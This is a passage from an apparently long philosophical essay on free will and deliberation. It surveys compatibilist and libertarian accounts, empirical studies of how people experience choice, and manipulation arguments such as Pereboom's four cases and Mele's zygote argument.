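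Gary Watson soon asked why a desire about desires should be any more the agent's own than her other desires, since it is only another desire and she might be alienated from it too. Frankfurt answered in 1987 with a comparison to arithmetic. Someone who has checked a sum and is satisfied with it can stop checking without being arbitrary, because she expects further checks to give the same result. Similarly, a person who endorses a motive wholeheartedly need not go on to endorse her endorsement.

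He also distinguished ranking a desire lower from rejecting it. If Ana puts her father before her research, she has only ranked the research lower, and she would naturally turn to it if the hospital withdrew its offer. But once she has rejected her fear of failure as a motive, she would not be content to be moved by it even if she lost her other reasons for going home. Endorsement therefore explains well why acting out of fear would be less her own, but it explains less about how she chose between her father and her work, because she may endorse both motives wholeheartedly.

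David Velleman thought that even Davidson's full chain of causes could occur without the agent taking part. He described a man who meets an old friend to settle a small disagreement. The conversation grows heated, and they part in anger. Later he realises that past grievances had led him to decide, without noticing, to end the friendship, and that this decision had shaped his words. His desires caused the decision and the decision caused his behaviour, but he feels that the words came from his resentment rather than from him.

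Velleman proposed in 1992 that the missing element was a desire to act in accordance with reasons, which drives practical thought itself. When Ana deliberates, this desire adds its force to whichever of her other motives seems to her to have the better reasons behind it. She can step back from her fear or even her love and ask whether to act on it, but she cannot step back from this desire while deliberating, because it moves her to ask the question. Velleman concluded that this desire plays the role people attribute to the agent. He appeals only to causes among mental states, so his account works equally well if determinism is true.

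Pereboom objects that Velleman's account fails when the reasons are balanced. If Ana's reasons for each post are equally good, a desire to follow the better reasons doesn't move her toward either one, and the agent as Velleman describes it cannot choose. If the desire were weaker, so that any action with good enough reasons satisfied it, she could act, but the desire would support both posts equally and something else would have to select one. Pereboom grants that determinists can reply that a perfect balance hardly ever occurs and that, when it does, the mind uses something like a throw of the dice. In that case, Ana's respect for reasons would narrow her options to the two posts, and a process that she would not regard as herself would select between them.

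### Policies and self-constitution

Michael Bratman thinks that people need not choose between reasons at random, because they make plans. His main idea is that a person can have policies about which considerations to count when she deliberates, and how much weight to give them. Ana might have a policy of giving great weight to her family when she decides about work, and none to the fear of embarrassment. Such a policy differs from a belief about what is valuable, because two doctors could agree that a life of research and a life near family are equally worthwhile and still adopt different policies.

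Bratman also has an answer to Watson's question about authority. Policies of this sort connect what a person does at different times. Because of her policy, Ana keeps in touch with her father's doctors, turns down the six-month trip and remembers why. John Locke explained a person's identity over time by connections of roughly this kind, such as memory. A policy that helps to connect the parts of a person's life therefore has a better claim to represent where she stands than a passing desire about desires, provided that it does not conflict with her other policies.

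Bratman's account is most convincing when the policy exists before the choice. If Ana already had a settled policy of putting family before work, her decision would express it, but she would hardly have been torn. If she adopts the policy in order to decide, adopting it is itself a choice that her earlier attitudes do not settle. Bratman can accept this because he is explaining what makes a choice a person's own, and a policy that Ana keeps over the following years can make the choice hers. Chang would say that Ana's commitment also creates a new reason, but Bratman's account does not require this.

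Christine Korsgaard gives choosing a larger part in making the agent. In *Self-Constitution* (2009), she adopts Plato's comparison of a person to a city. When citizens disagree and then vote, the result counts as the whole city's decision, even for the losing side, because the city's constitution gives the vote that authority. Similarly, Ana acts as a whole, rather than merely having one wish defeat another, when she decides on a principle that gives one consideration authority over the other. Korsgaard rejects the view that reason and the passions fight and whichever wins determines what the person does, because it leaves the person out.

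The principle has to be general. Korsgaard thinks that if Ana did whatever she most wanted at each moment, with no thought of deciding the same way in a similar case, nothing would distinguish her from the succession of her wants. By choosing on principle, she makes herself into one agent. This sounds paradoxical, since somebody has to be there to do the choosing. Korsgaard replies that living things are generally like this. A giraffe is already a giraffe when it starts eating leaves, and eating them keeps it one. Being an agent is likewise an activity that people keep up.

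In Korsgaard's view, other animals are agents too, but instincts guide them as chosen principles guide people. So if she is right, choosing between reasons makes only the human kind of agent. It is still doubtful that action requires as much unity as she says. Someone who gives in to temptation is at odds with herself, yet most people would say that giving in was something she did and can apologise for. Korsgaard treats such actions as defective, which concedes that an agent can act without being very unified. Unity also doesn't favour either post, since "family before work" and "work before family" could each unify Ana's life.

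### Responsiveness to reasons

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza leave aside which motive speaks for the agent and ask how well the process behind her action responds to reasons. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), they hold that people are morally responsible for an action only if it comes from a *moderately reasons-responsive* mechanism, such as ordinary deliberation. The test holds that mechanism fixed and asks what would happen if the reasons were different. It has two parts:

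- **Receptivity.** Across a range of cases, the agent would recognise reasons to do otherwise in a pattern that other people can understand. Some of the reasons must be moral ones.
- **Reactivity.** In at least one possible case where there is sufficient reason to do otherwise, she would recognise that reason and do otherwise because of it.

Suppose Ana would see a 20% pay cut as a decisive reason against the hospital post, but not a 50% cut. Unless she had some strange explanation, she would fail the first part, because her judgements make no sense together. She would fail the second if she would go home no matter what anyone offered or told her. An ordinary Ana would pass both parts, because she would understand that her father's recovery weakens the case for going home, and she would go abroad if he recovered.

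Fischer and Ravizza set a stricter requirement for recognising reasons than for acting on them. They could not require a person to act on every good reason she sees, since weak-willed people are responsible for what they do. They also argue that if the mechanism behind a person's action can react to one sufficient reason, it can react to any. Mele doubts this and describes Fred, whose fear of open spaces has kept him indoors for ten years. Fred will not even go next door for his daughter's wedding, though he would run out if his house were on fire. His mechanism can react to one sufficient reason, but it seems harsh to blame him for missing the wedding. Fischer and Ravizza could reply that a fire would set off a different mechanism, such as panic. They would then need a way to tell mechanisms apart, and they rely on intuition for that.

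None of this requires the ability to do otherwise. Jones, the voter in Frankfurt's example, passes the test, because his own deliberation would have responded to different reasons if the device had not been there. On this account, the mechanism must also be the agent's own, and whether it is depends partly on her history.

The test suits cases where one reason ought to win. Ana passes it in both run 731 and run 732, because her deliberation was equally responsive to reasons in each. The test can therefore show that either choice would be responsible, but it was not designed to identify what she added when her reasons allowed both.

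### Strawson's regress

Galen Strawson's argument raises the same question for all these accounts. In "The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility" (1994), he starts from the idea that people who act for reasons do what they do because of the way they are. To be *ultimately* responsible for what she does, Ana must then be ultimately responsible for the way she is, at least in the respects that matter. She must therefore have chosen, for reasons, to be that way. But to choose for reasons, she must already have had some principles of choice, and she must be responsible for these too. She would have to complete an endless series of choices, which nobody can do.

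For choices between reasons, the argument becomes a dilemma. Suppose Ana acted on her father's need rather than her hopes for her research. If she chose to act on that reason for a further reason, such as her conviction that family comes first, one can ask whether she also chose to be guided by that conviction. If she chose it for no further reason, her selection looks arbitrary, like picking a can of soup.

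Searle seems to face the dilemma, since he describes the agent as choosing which reasons to act on. He could reply that there is no separate act of choosing a reason, and that Ana selects her reason simply by choosing to go home for her father's sake. Kane can say the same of his torn businesswoman. This reply stops the regress, because each choice has a reason and there is no second choice behind it. But Searle and Kane must then accept the other half of the dilemma, that there is no reason why Ana acted on this consideration instead of the competing one, which is how the difference between runs 731 and 732 looked from outside.

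Nozick tried to avoid both halves of the dilemma by suggesting that a decision can give weight to a principle that supports the decision itself. Ana's decision to go home might give authority to the principle that family comes first, which then justifies her going home, so she has a reason and needs no earlier one. But a decision to go abroad could have justified itself equally well by the principle that one should not waste a talent. Self-support makes either decision coherent, but it doesn't explain why she made one rather than the other.

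The other half troubles compatibilists less. They agree that Ana's reasons eventually rest on something she did not choose, such as her love for her father or her concern to act on good reasons, but they deny that this makes the choice any less hers. Nobody thinks a mathematician's proof belongs to someone else because she never chose to find valid arguments convincing. Strawson has in mind a demanding kind of responsibility, one that could make it just to reward some people in heaven and torment others in hell. Even if Ana lacks that, she may still have acted on a reason she endorses, in line with a policy she keeps, after deliberation that would have gone differently if her father had been well.

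The reply works best where Ana's attitudes favour one post. Where they don't, the compatibilist also has to cite something that settled her choice without being a reason for it, perhaps a memory that came to mind or her mood that evening. That memory or mood may have been determined since before she was born, but from Ana's point of view this is little better than its being undetermined, because she didn't choose it in either case. She can still decide how to treat the result, by standing by it as a precedent or a policy, or by thinking again before the offers expire.

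## Surveys and laboratory studies of human choice

Philosophers often appeal to what choosing feels like, and tend to assume it feels the same to everyone. Searle told readers that if they paid attention to their ordinary actions, they would sense that they could be doing something else, "all other conditions remaining the same". John Stuart Mill, by contrast, reported that whenever he imagined having acted differently, he also imagined an earlier difference, such as knowing something he had not known or wanting something more than he had. Researchers have since asked people with no theory to defend what choosing feels like to them.

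### Whether choices feel undetermined

In *The Phenomenology of Free Will*, Nahmias, Morris and colleagues (2004) surveyed 96 undergraduates who had not yet studied free will. The students imagined or remembered making a tough decision and thinking "I could have chosen otherwise", then said what they meant by it. Of these students, 35 per cent meant that they could have chosen otherwise even if everything at that moment had been exactly the same. Another 62 per cent meant that they could have done so only if something had been different, such as what came to mind or what they wanted, and 3 per cent meant neither.

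The researchers also presented J. L. Austin's example of a missed putt to 33 people. Austin insisted that he could have holed it under exactly the same conditions. Only 24 per cent agreed, while 43 per cent said they could have holed it only if something had been different.

These answers seem to favour Mill. But as Nahmias and colleagues acknowledge, a libertarian can say that the "something different" was under the person's control. A student might mean that she could have given one reason more weight, and would then have chosen otherwise.

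In *Phenomenal Abilities*, Deery, Bedke and Nichols (2013) raise other objections. The students were thinking about past decisions, after the feeling of choosing had gone. The decisions were also hard ones, so someone like Luther might have said "only if something had been different" to express how committed he was. Nobody checked that the students understood the answer choices.

Deery and colleagues ran three studies with people they recruited online. Participants considered a choice and rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that they could take either option. Most agreed. The researchers then taught them about determinism, which they called "causal completeness", explaining that if the whole past were replayed, Barack Obama would again pick Joe Biden as his running mate. To continue, participants had to answer questions about this correctly, with a second chance if they failed. Finally,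 they rated whether causal completeness would make their earlier statement mistaken, or mean that they couldn't really have chosen differently. A rating above 4 counted as incompatibilist.

| Choice | People who reached the final question | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| Steering a sled left or right, imagined as happening now | 27 | 4.93 |
| Steering the sled, imagined as happening years ago | 45 | 5.24 |
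| Giving 50 cents to one of two tree charities, imagined | 35 | 5.60 |
| Giving 50 cents to one of two tree charities, real | 37 | 5.78 |
| Giving 50 cents to a tree charity or a childhood cancer charity, real | 40 | 5.85 |
| Pressing one of two buttons, one of which paid a 5-cent bonus, real | 41 | 5.34 |

All six means were significantly above 4. The training improved on the earlier survey, but it may have influenced the answers. Participants had just learned that under causal completeness Obama "had to" pick Biden. When most of them then agreed that they "couldn't really have chosen differently", they may have been using "couldn't" in the sense they had just learned, rather than the sense they had in mind when they said they could choose either. The sled questions avoided this wording by asking whether something was mistaken. Their ratings were the lowest, though still incompatibilist.

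Deery and colleagues also tested whether people could tell real openness from mere uncertainty. They asked 38 other participants whether causal completeness would mean that they had known in advance which button paid the bonus. The mean was 2.66, so most people saw that ignorance is compatible with determinism. But the question was about not knowing where the bonus is, whereas Kapitan and Pereboom think deliberation requires not knowing which button one will press.

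The results bear on whether people merely fail to experience sufficient causes of their decisions, as Searle carefully puts it, or experience their decisions as lacking such causes. The answers seem to favour the second, because only that experience would be mistaken if determinism were true. Terry Horgan, however, distinguishes what an experience presents from what people judge about it. He thinks philosophical questions about freedom push people to interpret it unusually strictly. Deery and colleagues reply that people's judgements are at least some evidence of what their experience is like.

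Deery and colleagues conclude that people's beliefs about their own deliberation conflict with determinism. This does not refute deliberation compatibilism, because people might be able to revise those beliefs, and even if they can't, some other rational being might deliberate without them. Deery and colleagues also do not treat the feeling that choices are undetermined as evidence that they are.

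Libertarians face a further problem if they appeal to how choosing feels. Van Inwagen and Kane think people are most clearly free when they are torn, but people seem to feel less free then. Nahmias and colleagues describe surveys by Malcolm Westcott, who asked people how free they felt in seven kinds of situation. They felt least free when deciding between two important and apparently equal options. In a 1927 study, Honoria Wells and five other trained observers chose between pairs of drinks over hundreds of trials. When they liked or disliked both drinks about equally, they reported discomfort and less control. A libertarian can reply that people can be free without feeling free, but this also makes the feeling weaker evidence for her theory.

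### What people think determinism rules out

Someone could experience her choices as undetermined and still think that determined choices can be free, so researchers also ask about free will directly. Carstensen (2021), in *Freedom and Chance*, reports two experiments. In the first, laypeople tended to think that free will is incompatible with determinism but compatible with chance. The second compared physicalists, who think everything is physical, with dualists, who believe in a separate, non-physical mind. The physicalists at first seemed to understand free will differently, but many had taken determinism to mean that mental states have no effect on what people do. After correcting for this mistake, Carstensen found no real difference between the groups. He and three colleagues published "Dualists and physicalists agree, free will is incompatible with determinism" in 2025.

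The finding about chance suggests that most people do not share the worry raised by the thousand replays of Ana's decision. This does not show that the worry is mistaken, since people who accept some chance in their decisions may never have considered what makes one replay differ from the next.

List cites the 2025 article to support his claim that free will, as commonly understood, requires alternative courses of action. The article gives less support to his notion of agential possibility, which allows such alternatives in a deterministic world, because people who say that determinism rules out free will seem to require more than this.

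Misunderstandings of determinism may be hard to correct. Knobe (2025), in *Do People Think That Free Will Is Incompatible with Determinism?*, discusses studies in which people read about a universe where earlier events completely cause everything that happens. Most say that nobody there could be morally responsible. They also say that people's actions there would not depend on their beliefs and values. This does not follow, because beliefs and values could be among the causes. Yet people say that a computer's output in the same universe would depend on its data and code. They also think that someone there could give in to a craving for ice cream but could not resist one.

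The computer result casts some doubt on Deery and colleagues' training. To check that nobody thought events would happen whatever came before, they asked whether Mount St Helens would have erupted without the earthquake that caused it. About a fifth of participants got this wrong at first, and fewer than 3 per cent still did after correction. But someone who understands determinism in the case of a volcano could still misunderstand it when applied to a person.

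Knobe thinks researchers should take the strange answers at face value, as evidence that people have extreme views about determinism. Sam Murray disagrees, citing a study with Thomas Nadelhoffer and Elise Dykhuis. A fair number of their participants agreed both that a person would do something "no matter what" and that there was at least a slight chance he could have chosen not to, even if everything had been the same. Murray suspects that people who have not studied philosophy have no concept of determinism. Knobe answers that they have conflicting intuitions, as philosophers do. If either is right, finding that most people favor incompatibilism does not show that they have a settled view.

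David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed professional philosophers in 2020 and received 1,785 responses. About 59 per cent of those who answered the question on free will accepted or leaned towards compatibilism, 19 per cent libertarianism and 11 per cent the view that there is no free will. These philosophers understand determinism, but the survey question did not cover deliberation or leeway, the ability to do otherwise. A philosopher who thinks determinism rules out leeway would still count as a compatibilist if she agreed with Harry Frankfurt that responsibility does not require it. So the figures do not show how many philosophers think determinism leaves Ana a choice between two jobs.

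### Kissel on why people believe it

Timothy O'Connor holds that people should trust their experience of choosing unless they have strong reasons not to. One such reason would be an explanation of why choices seem undetermined whether or not they are. Kissel (2022) looks for such an explanation in *Thinking Reasonably about Indeterministic Choice Beliefs*.

The usual explanation, which Kissel traces to Spinoza, is that people notice nothing making their choices inevitable, so they infer that nothing does. Kissel replies that people do not reason this way elsewhere. If a ball lands in a potted plant and the lights go out immediately afterwards, people see nothing making the lights go out, but they assume a hidden cause rather than conclude that the event was undetermined. The explanation is therefore incomplete without a reason why people don't also assume hidden causes for their choices.

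One suggestion is that people think their choices are undetermined because they overestimate how well they understand their own minds, as they do with locks and bicycles. If they think they can see everything that influences a choice, and they find no cause that made it inevitable, they will conclude that there was none. But Kissel points out that people make this mistake about things they regard as deterministic mechanisms. The suggestion would then assume that people regard choices as determined, which contradicts the belief it is meant to explain.

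Kissel proposes starting from reasons, which people *do* experience. Suppose someone has decided to eat wholesome food and has three dishes in front of her, one rich in protein, one in vitamins and one in energy. Her reasons don't compel her to take any particular dish, and she can feel this as she considers each in turn. She may then confuse the lack of a compelling reason with the lack of a compelling cause. Ana would be especially likely to make this mistake, because her reasons leave both jobs reasonable.

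A little evidence supports the starting point. Nahmias and colleagues asked 12 people to think aloud while choosing between three apartments. Most simply mentioned what they liked and disliked about each.

The harder part is getting from reasons to causes. Kissel tries two routes and rejects both:

- **Reasons instead of causes.** People might think that choices rest on reasons and so are not the sort of thing that has causes. But beliefs rest on reasons too, and people do not generally think that their beliefs are undetermined. There is also evidence that people think of reasons as causes.
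- **Reasons as causes.** People might think that their reasons did not necessitate the choice, that reasons are causes, and so that no cause necessitated it. But this works only if reasons are the only causes. It also uses "necessitate" in two senses, first for what a person rationally must do and then for what has to happen.

He suggests, but does not develop, a weaker third version in which people take the lack of a compelling reason as *evidence* that there was no compelling cause. He concedes that none of these accounts yet manages to be compelling while also avoiding overgeneralisation, fitting the science and presenting people's inference as reasonable.

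The charity choices in Deery and colleagues' second study are a rough test of whether the feeling that a choice is open comes from balanced reasons. If it does, the feeling should be weaker when one option seems clearly better. In one condition, 90 per cent of those who reached the final question chose the cancer charity, so most presumably found the choice easy. Yet 43 of the 50 participants included in that condition agreed that they could choose either charity, compared with 39 of 42 in the real choice between the tree charities. The small difference is in the direction Kissel would expect, but it could easily be due to chance. He could add that even people facing the clearer choice were free to care more about trees.

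If someone completed Kissel's explanation, it would show that people would believe their choices were undetermined even if they weren't. The belief would then no longer be evidence for libertarianism, though it might still be true. People might also still have to presume that their options are open in order to deliberate, even if that presumption comes from a confusion.

### Weakening the belief in free will

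Psychologists have also tested whether changing people's belief in free will changes how they behave. In 2008 Kathleen Vohs and Jonathan Schooler gave some participants a passage by Francis Crick arguing against free will and gave others a passage from the same book that did not mention it. In a second experiment, participants considered statements for or against free will. Those exposed to the arguments against free will reported believing in it less and were more willing to cheat on a test. Other researchers then reported that similar methods made people more aggressive and conformist, less helpful and grateful, and less inclined to punish wrongdoers for retribution.

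Many of these results did not replicate. A large project to repeat 100 psychological findings failed to reproduce Vohs and Schooler's. Monroe, Brady and Malle (2016) ran four studies and found no effect on moral behaviour, blame or punishment. These failures could mean that the new studies missed a real effect, that the method does not change beliefs, or that it changes beliefs but nothing else.

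In *Manipulating Belief in Free Will and Its Downstream Consequences* (2022), Genschow, Cracco and colleagues, including Schooler, combined 145 experiments to test whether changing people's belief in free will affects their behaviour. Of these experiments, 95 were unpublished, which matters because journals tend to prefer positive results. Exposure to arguments against free will reduced belief in free will and increased belief in determinism, but the researchers found no evidence that this exposure affected behaviour or the other outcomes measured.

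FORRT's *Prosocial Benefits of Feeling Free*, an entry in a database of replications, records a 2023 study in which people who believed more strongly in free will were more willing to help others. This correlation does not show that the belief makes people helpful. According to the study's title, belief in dualism predicts helping better than belief in free will does.

The meta-analysis is hard to reconcile with the surveys. If people think that nobody could resist a craving in a deterministic universe, one would expect encouraging them to believe in determinism to change how they act. Perhaps a short text doesn't change their beliefs enough, or perhaps people's views about the universe have little to do with how they live. Murray's suspicion that most people have no concept of determinism would also explain the mismatch.

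The experiments provide only limited evidence about the belief claim. Levy wanted to know whether people could accept determinism and still deliberate without great psychological strain. Participants who moved towards determinism apparently went on much as before, which is weak evidence that they can. But the questionnaires measured general beliefs about free will, and a participant could lower her rating while still presuming that she could tick either box on the next page. Van Inwagen would expect people to be inconsistent in this way.

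### Brain activity before a choice

Benjamin Libet asked people to make small finger movements whenever they felt like it and to use a clock to note when they first felt the urge. In 1983 he and his colleagues reported that a slow build-up of electrical activity in the brain, the readiness potential, began several hundred milliseconds before the urge. Many writers took this to show that the brain decides before the person is aware of the decision.

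In 2012 Aaron Schurger, Jacobo Sitt and Stanislas Dehaene offered a different explanation. They proposed that brain activity drifts up and down at random, and that someone with no reason to move at one moment rather than another may move when the drift crosses a threshold. When researchers average the activity leading up to many such movements, the drift looks like a steady build-up, even though the brain had not settled on moving when the build-up began.

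Libet's participants chose when to move, but had no reason to prefer one moment to another. Uri Maoz, Gideon Yaffe, Christof Koch and Liad Mudrik asked in 2019 whether the readiness potential also comes before decisions that people have reasons to care about. They recorded the brain activity of 18 people who chose between two charities in each round. In some rounds, the chosen charity could receive $1,000, and in others, both could receive $500 regardless of the choice. Participants had rated the charities beforehand, so the researchers could make some pairs easy to decide between and others hard.

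The expected readiness potential appeared before the arbitrary presses, but the researchers did not find it before the decisions that mattered, whether easy or hard. Like Schurger's team, they proposed that random drift drives the arbitrary presses. In their model, what people value drives the decisions that matter.

The hard pairs are the closest of these cases to Ana's decision. If the result holds, we can't assume that Libet's findings apply to her, or that a torn person deciding something important is just picking. But 18 people is a small sample, and something earlier could have settled the choice without producing a signal at the scalp. When the money depended on their choice, participants mostly chose the charities they had already rated more highly, so some of the causes were in place before the pair appeared.

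In 2021 Eoin Travers and Patrick Haggard reported that, in a gambling task, a similar signal was larger before guesses than before choices based on evidence, which fits the charity study. But the signal was no larger when the evidence was weak than when it was strong, so it may have more to do with acting without outside evidence than with being uncertain.

### Reasons for choices people did not make

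Even if reasons guide important decisions, people may not know which reasons guided them. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive. In three of the fifteen rounds, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the switch at the time in about 13 per cent of these rounds, and in only about a quarter even when later reports of suspicion were counted.

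In the other rounds, people explained a choice they had not made, and their explanations were about as detailed and confident as those for their real choices. Some mentioned things that could not have influenced them, such as earrings that only the rejected woman wore. The researchers called this *choice blindness*, and others have since run comparable tests on language models.

The effect has also appeared in studies that didn't use photographs. In 2010 Hall and colleagues switched the jams and teas that 180 supermarket shoppers had chosen, and the shoppers noticed fewer than a third of the switches. In 2012 the researchers had 160 people answer a questionnaire about moral issues, then secretly reversed the meaning of two statements. Sixty-nine per cent of the participants accepted at least one reversed statement as their own view, and many argued for it.

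Someone who can invent a reason for a choice she did not make may still give accurate reasons for the ones she did, so the experiments don't show that people always make up their reasons afterwards. People may also miss a switch because they forget the original face, trust the experimenter or had little preference. In 2013 Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the face experiment with an interviewer who helped participants recall how they had chosen. These participants noticed about 80 per cent of the switches, compared with about a third without this help. So people can often recall how they chose but don't unless someone prompts them.

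Ana would notice if she were given a job she hadn't chosen. It would be easier to persuade her that she had chosen her job for a reason that hadn't motivated her. Her explanation might be sincere and sound just like a true one, so the self-deception in the objection to Ginet seems like something that could easily happen.

Accepting a false account can also change what people want. In a 2014 study by Johansson and colleagues, people who chose between the same faces a second time tended to prefer the ones they had been falsely told they chose the first time. Nozick and Bratman think standing by a choice can help make it a person's own. These participants seem to have stood by choices they never made, so standing by a choice does not prove that the person made it.

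### Why no experiment can replay a choice

A direct test of whether Ana could have gone abroad would require returning her and everything else to exactly the same state and letting her decide again. Experimenters can repeat a question, but they cannot restore the state a participant was in when she first answered it. A participant who presses left in one round and right in the next has changed in between, if only because she remembers pressing left, so her switch is compatible with determinism. If she presses left every time, her choices might still have been undetermined, because people with a clear preference often repeat their choices.

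Predicting choices from brain activity does not settle whether those choices are determined. In 2008 Chun Siong Soon and colleagues used brain scans to predict which of two buttons people would press, several seconds before they said they had decided. The predictions were right about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The choices could have been determined and the scans too coarse to show all the causes, or the earlier brain activity could have made one button more likely without fixing the choice.

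With better instruments, researchers might find a truly random event in a nerve cell that tips a decision like Ana's. This would show that the past had left both jobs possible, but not that she controlled which one she took. Traditional compatibilists think that whether both jobs are open to her depends on what would happen if she chose each, and she could learn most of that by asking the two employers.

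## Philosophical arguments about agents shaped by design or training

Philosophers have asked what would follow if someone had deliberately determined Ana's decision. Suppose Ana takes the hospital post because she loves her father, then learns that a scientist gave her this love so that she would take the post. Her reasons are as good as before, but she may doubt that the choice was hers. If the scientist's work makes the choice less hers, it is hard to say why her genes and upbringing do not, since she did not choose those either.

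### Pereboom's four cases

Pereboom's argument, first published in 1995, is about Professor Plum, who kills Ms White for his own advantage. In every version, Plum meets the conditions that compatibilists usually set. He is often selfish, so the murder fits his character. He endorses the desire he acts on, as Frankfurt requires. His reasoning also responds to reasons, because he would have spared White if killing her had threatened to cost him enough. The versions differ in what made him reason as he did:

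1. Neuroscientists can alter Plum's brain by remote control. Just before he starts thinking about White, they press a button that makes his reasoning strongly selfish, which guarantees that he will decide to kill her.
2. Neuroscientists programmed Plum at the start of his life to reason selfishly much of the time. This guarantees that he will decide to kill White in the circumstances he now faces.
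3. Plum's community trained him to reason this way, and finished before he was old enough to prevent or change the training.
4. Nobody interfered with Plum. He had an ordinary upbringing in a deterministic world, and the past and the laws of nature guarantee his decision.

Pereboom thinks Plum is clearly not responsible in the first case, in the sense of deserving blame. He finds no difference between any case and the next that could make Plum responsible. For example, it should not matter whether the neuroscientists act seconds or decades before the murder. He concludes that Plum is not responsible in the fourth case either. According to Pereboom, the best explanation is that factors beyond Plum's control determined his decision in all four cases.

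A compatibilist can give what philosophers call a soft-line reply, which identifies a difference that Pereboom missed. In *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, Buckareff argues that the direct manipulation in the first case changes the kind of causal process that leads to Plum's decision, so the decision is no longer an exercise of Plum's own agency. Similarly, the desires of Davidson's nervous climber made him let go of the rope, but he did not do so intentionally. Pereboom thinks that pressing the button leaves Plum's agency intact, much as a disgusting smell might affect someone's decision without taking it over. Even if Buckareff is right, Pereboom could start from the second case, where the neuroscientists finished their work long ago, although it is less obvious there that Plum is not responsible.

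### Mele's designed child

Mele's zygote argument also involves a designer who finishes early. The goddess Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She knows the complete state of her deterministic universe and its laws, and works out that a particular zygote, or fertilised egg, would grow into a man who brings the event about. She assembles this zygote in a woman called Mary. The man, Ernie, grows up sane and self-controlled. Thirty years later he deliberates, judges that a certain action is best and does it, exactly as Diana planned. The argument has two premises:

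1. Because of how Diana produced his zygote, Ernie does not act freely and is not morally responsible for what he does.
2. As far as freedom and responsibility are concerned, there is no significant difference between how Ernie's zygote came about and how an ordinary zygote comes about in a deterministic universe.

Mele originally concluded that determinism prevents free will. In *The Zygote Argument is invalid* (2015), Kristin Mickelson objected that this does not follow from his premises, which imply at most that nobody in a deterministic universe is free. Determinism might not be the reason, because free will might be impossible in every universe, as Galen Strawson's regress argument suggests. Mele then weakened his conclusion, leaving open what prevents free will. Pereboom uses an extra step, his claim about the best explanation, to fill this gap.

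John Martin Fischer rejects the first premise. In *Zygote Argument Remixed*, he imagines a couple, John and Mary, who conceive Ernie in the usual way because they want him to perform a particular action thirty years later. Fischer thinks their intentions do not affect whether the adult Ernie is responsible for that action, so Diana's should not either. A defender of Mele's premise could answer that Diana's plan cannot fail, whereas parents can only hope that theirs succeeds. But Ernie would do the same thing for the same reasons whether his maker was certain of the result or just lucky.

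Stephen Kearns's *Aborting the zygote argument* (2012) examines four ways of understanding the argument and concludes that it does not threaten compatibilism. One general difficulty is that the more Diana's planning explains why Ernie seems unfree, the less he resembles people whom nobody planned, which puts the argument's two premises in tension.

### Accepting that the designed agent is free

Hard-line compatibilists say that a designed or manipulated agent can be free and responsible. Frankfurt held that if a manipulator gives someone a whole new character, that person is responsible for what the character leads her to do, provided she identifies with her motives. Circumstances beyond people's control form their characters anyway, and he thought it made no difference if those circumstances included somebody else's plans.

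This view is easier to accept for Ernie than for someone who already had a character. If a scientist replaced Ana's love of research with contempt for it overnight, and she woke up wholeheartedly content, Frankfurt would have to count her refusal of the research post as fully her own.

Michael McKenna takes a more cautious hard line by reading Pereboom's cases in reverse. He starts with the fourth, in which Plum is an ordinary selfish man in a deterministic world. Only someone who has already rejected compatibilism will find it obvious that this man is not responsible. If nothing relevant changes from case to case, the same is true of the first. McKenna needs to show only that Pereboom cannot assume Plum is not responsible, not to prove that he is.

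Pereboom replies that people who are undecided about the fourth case should let the first one influence them, because it brings out causes they normally overlook. This is a fair point, but the neuroscientists in the first case may also distract readers from Plum's own reasoning, which is equally selfish and competent in every case. So a reader's conclusion is likely to depend on which of the two cases she trusts more.

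### Requiring the right history

Mele's example of Ann and Beth suggests that whether an agent's choices are her own depends partly on how she came to have her values. Ann is a philosopher who works long hours because she has come to value philosophy above almost everything else. Her colleague Beth is equally talented but has other interests. Their dean secretly hires brainwashers to give Beth values like Ann's. The next morning Beth reflects on her new priorities and endorses them wholeheartedly. Both women now work long hours because of similar values that they endorse equally, but Beth's choice to do so seems less her own.

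Mele explains this by the fact that the brainwashers removed values Beth had and bypassed her ability to assess and change her values for herself. His requirement is negative, since it only rules out certain events in an agent's past. Someone who came into existence a moment ago could satisfy it, because nobody has bypassed anything in her.

Fischer and Ravizza hold that the process behind an agent's actions becomes her own when she takes responsibility for it. To do this, she must see herself as an agent whose choices have effects, accept that other people may fairly praise or blame her for those choices, and base this view of herself on evidence. Children usually come to see themselves this way as adults respond to what they do. Ernie can do the same, so he can be responsible despite Diana's plan.

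A manipulator could implant this view of oneself along with everything else. Fischer and Ravizza try to exclude that by requiring the view to be based on evidence, but a thorough manipulator might supply false memories as evidence. Fischer and Ravizza then have to specify which evidence counts, and they may also need a claim about where the evidence came from.

Mele's requirement explains Beth's case better than Ernie's, because Diana removes nothing from Ernie, who does not exist until she has finished creating him. Anyone who thinks Ernie is unfree therefore needs a different explanation, and incompatibilists will say that determinism makes him unfree.

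### Deliberating while expecting manipulation

These arguments are about whether a manipulated agent is responsible. In *Deliberating in the presence of manipulation*, Cohen asks whether someone who *expects* to be manipulated can deliberate. He concedes that the belief-in-ability principle is probably false, so he needs a new argument to show that determinists cannot deliberate rationally.

His character Betty can press one of two buttons. The left one pays her $1,000, which would help with her debts. The right one sends the money to the charity Oxfam, which would help people much worse off. She believes that neuroscientists have tossed a coin to decide whether to strengthen or weaken her selfishness while she deliberates. If they strengthen it, she will press left, and if they weaken it, she will press right. They will not change her judgement about which button she has most reason to press,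 but she will press the one they have selected whatever she judges. She does not know how the coin fell.

Cohen argues that Betty meets every condition deliberation compatibilists have proposed. Both buttons are epistemically open to her. She also passes Pereboom's test of efficacy, because she believes that under *normal* conditions she would press the button she judged best. Her present conditions are not normal, but the test needs that qualification because people who know they may be weak-willed can still deliberate. Yet Betty seems unable to deliberate rationally about which button to press. Nelkin, who thinks determinists can deliberate, has the same reaction to a similar case.

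Cohen supports this verdict with the principle that someone cannot rationally deliberate about whether to allow an event if she believes that another agent's action will either guarantee the event or rule it out, and that she has no influence over which. For example, Alex is watching billiards on television and knows that the player's next shot will pocket either a striped ball or a solid one. He cannot deliberate about which ball to allow into the pocket, because he has no influence over the player. Betty likewise has no influence over the neuroscientists.

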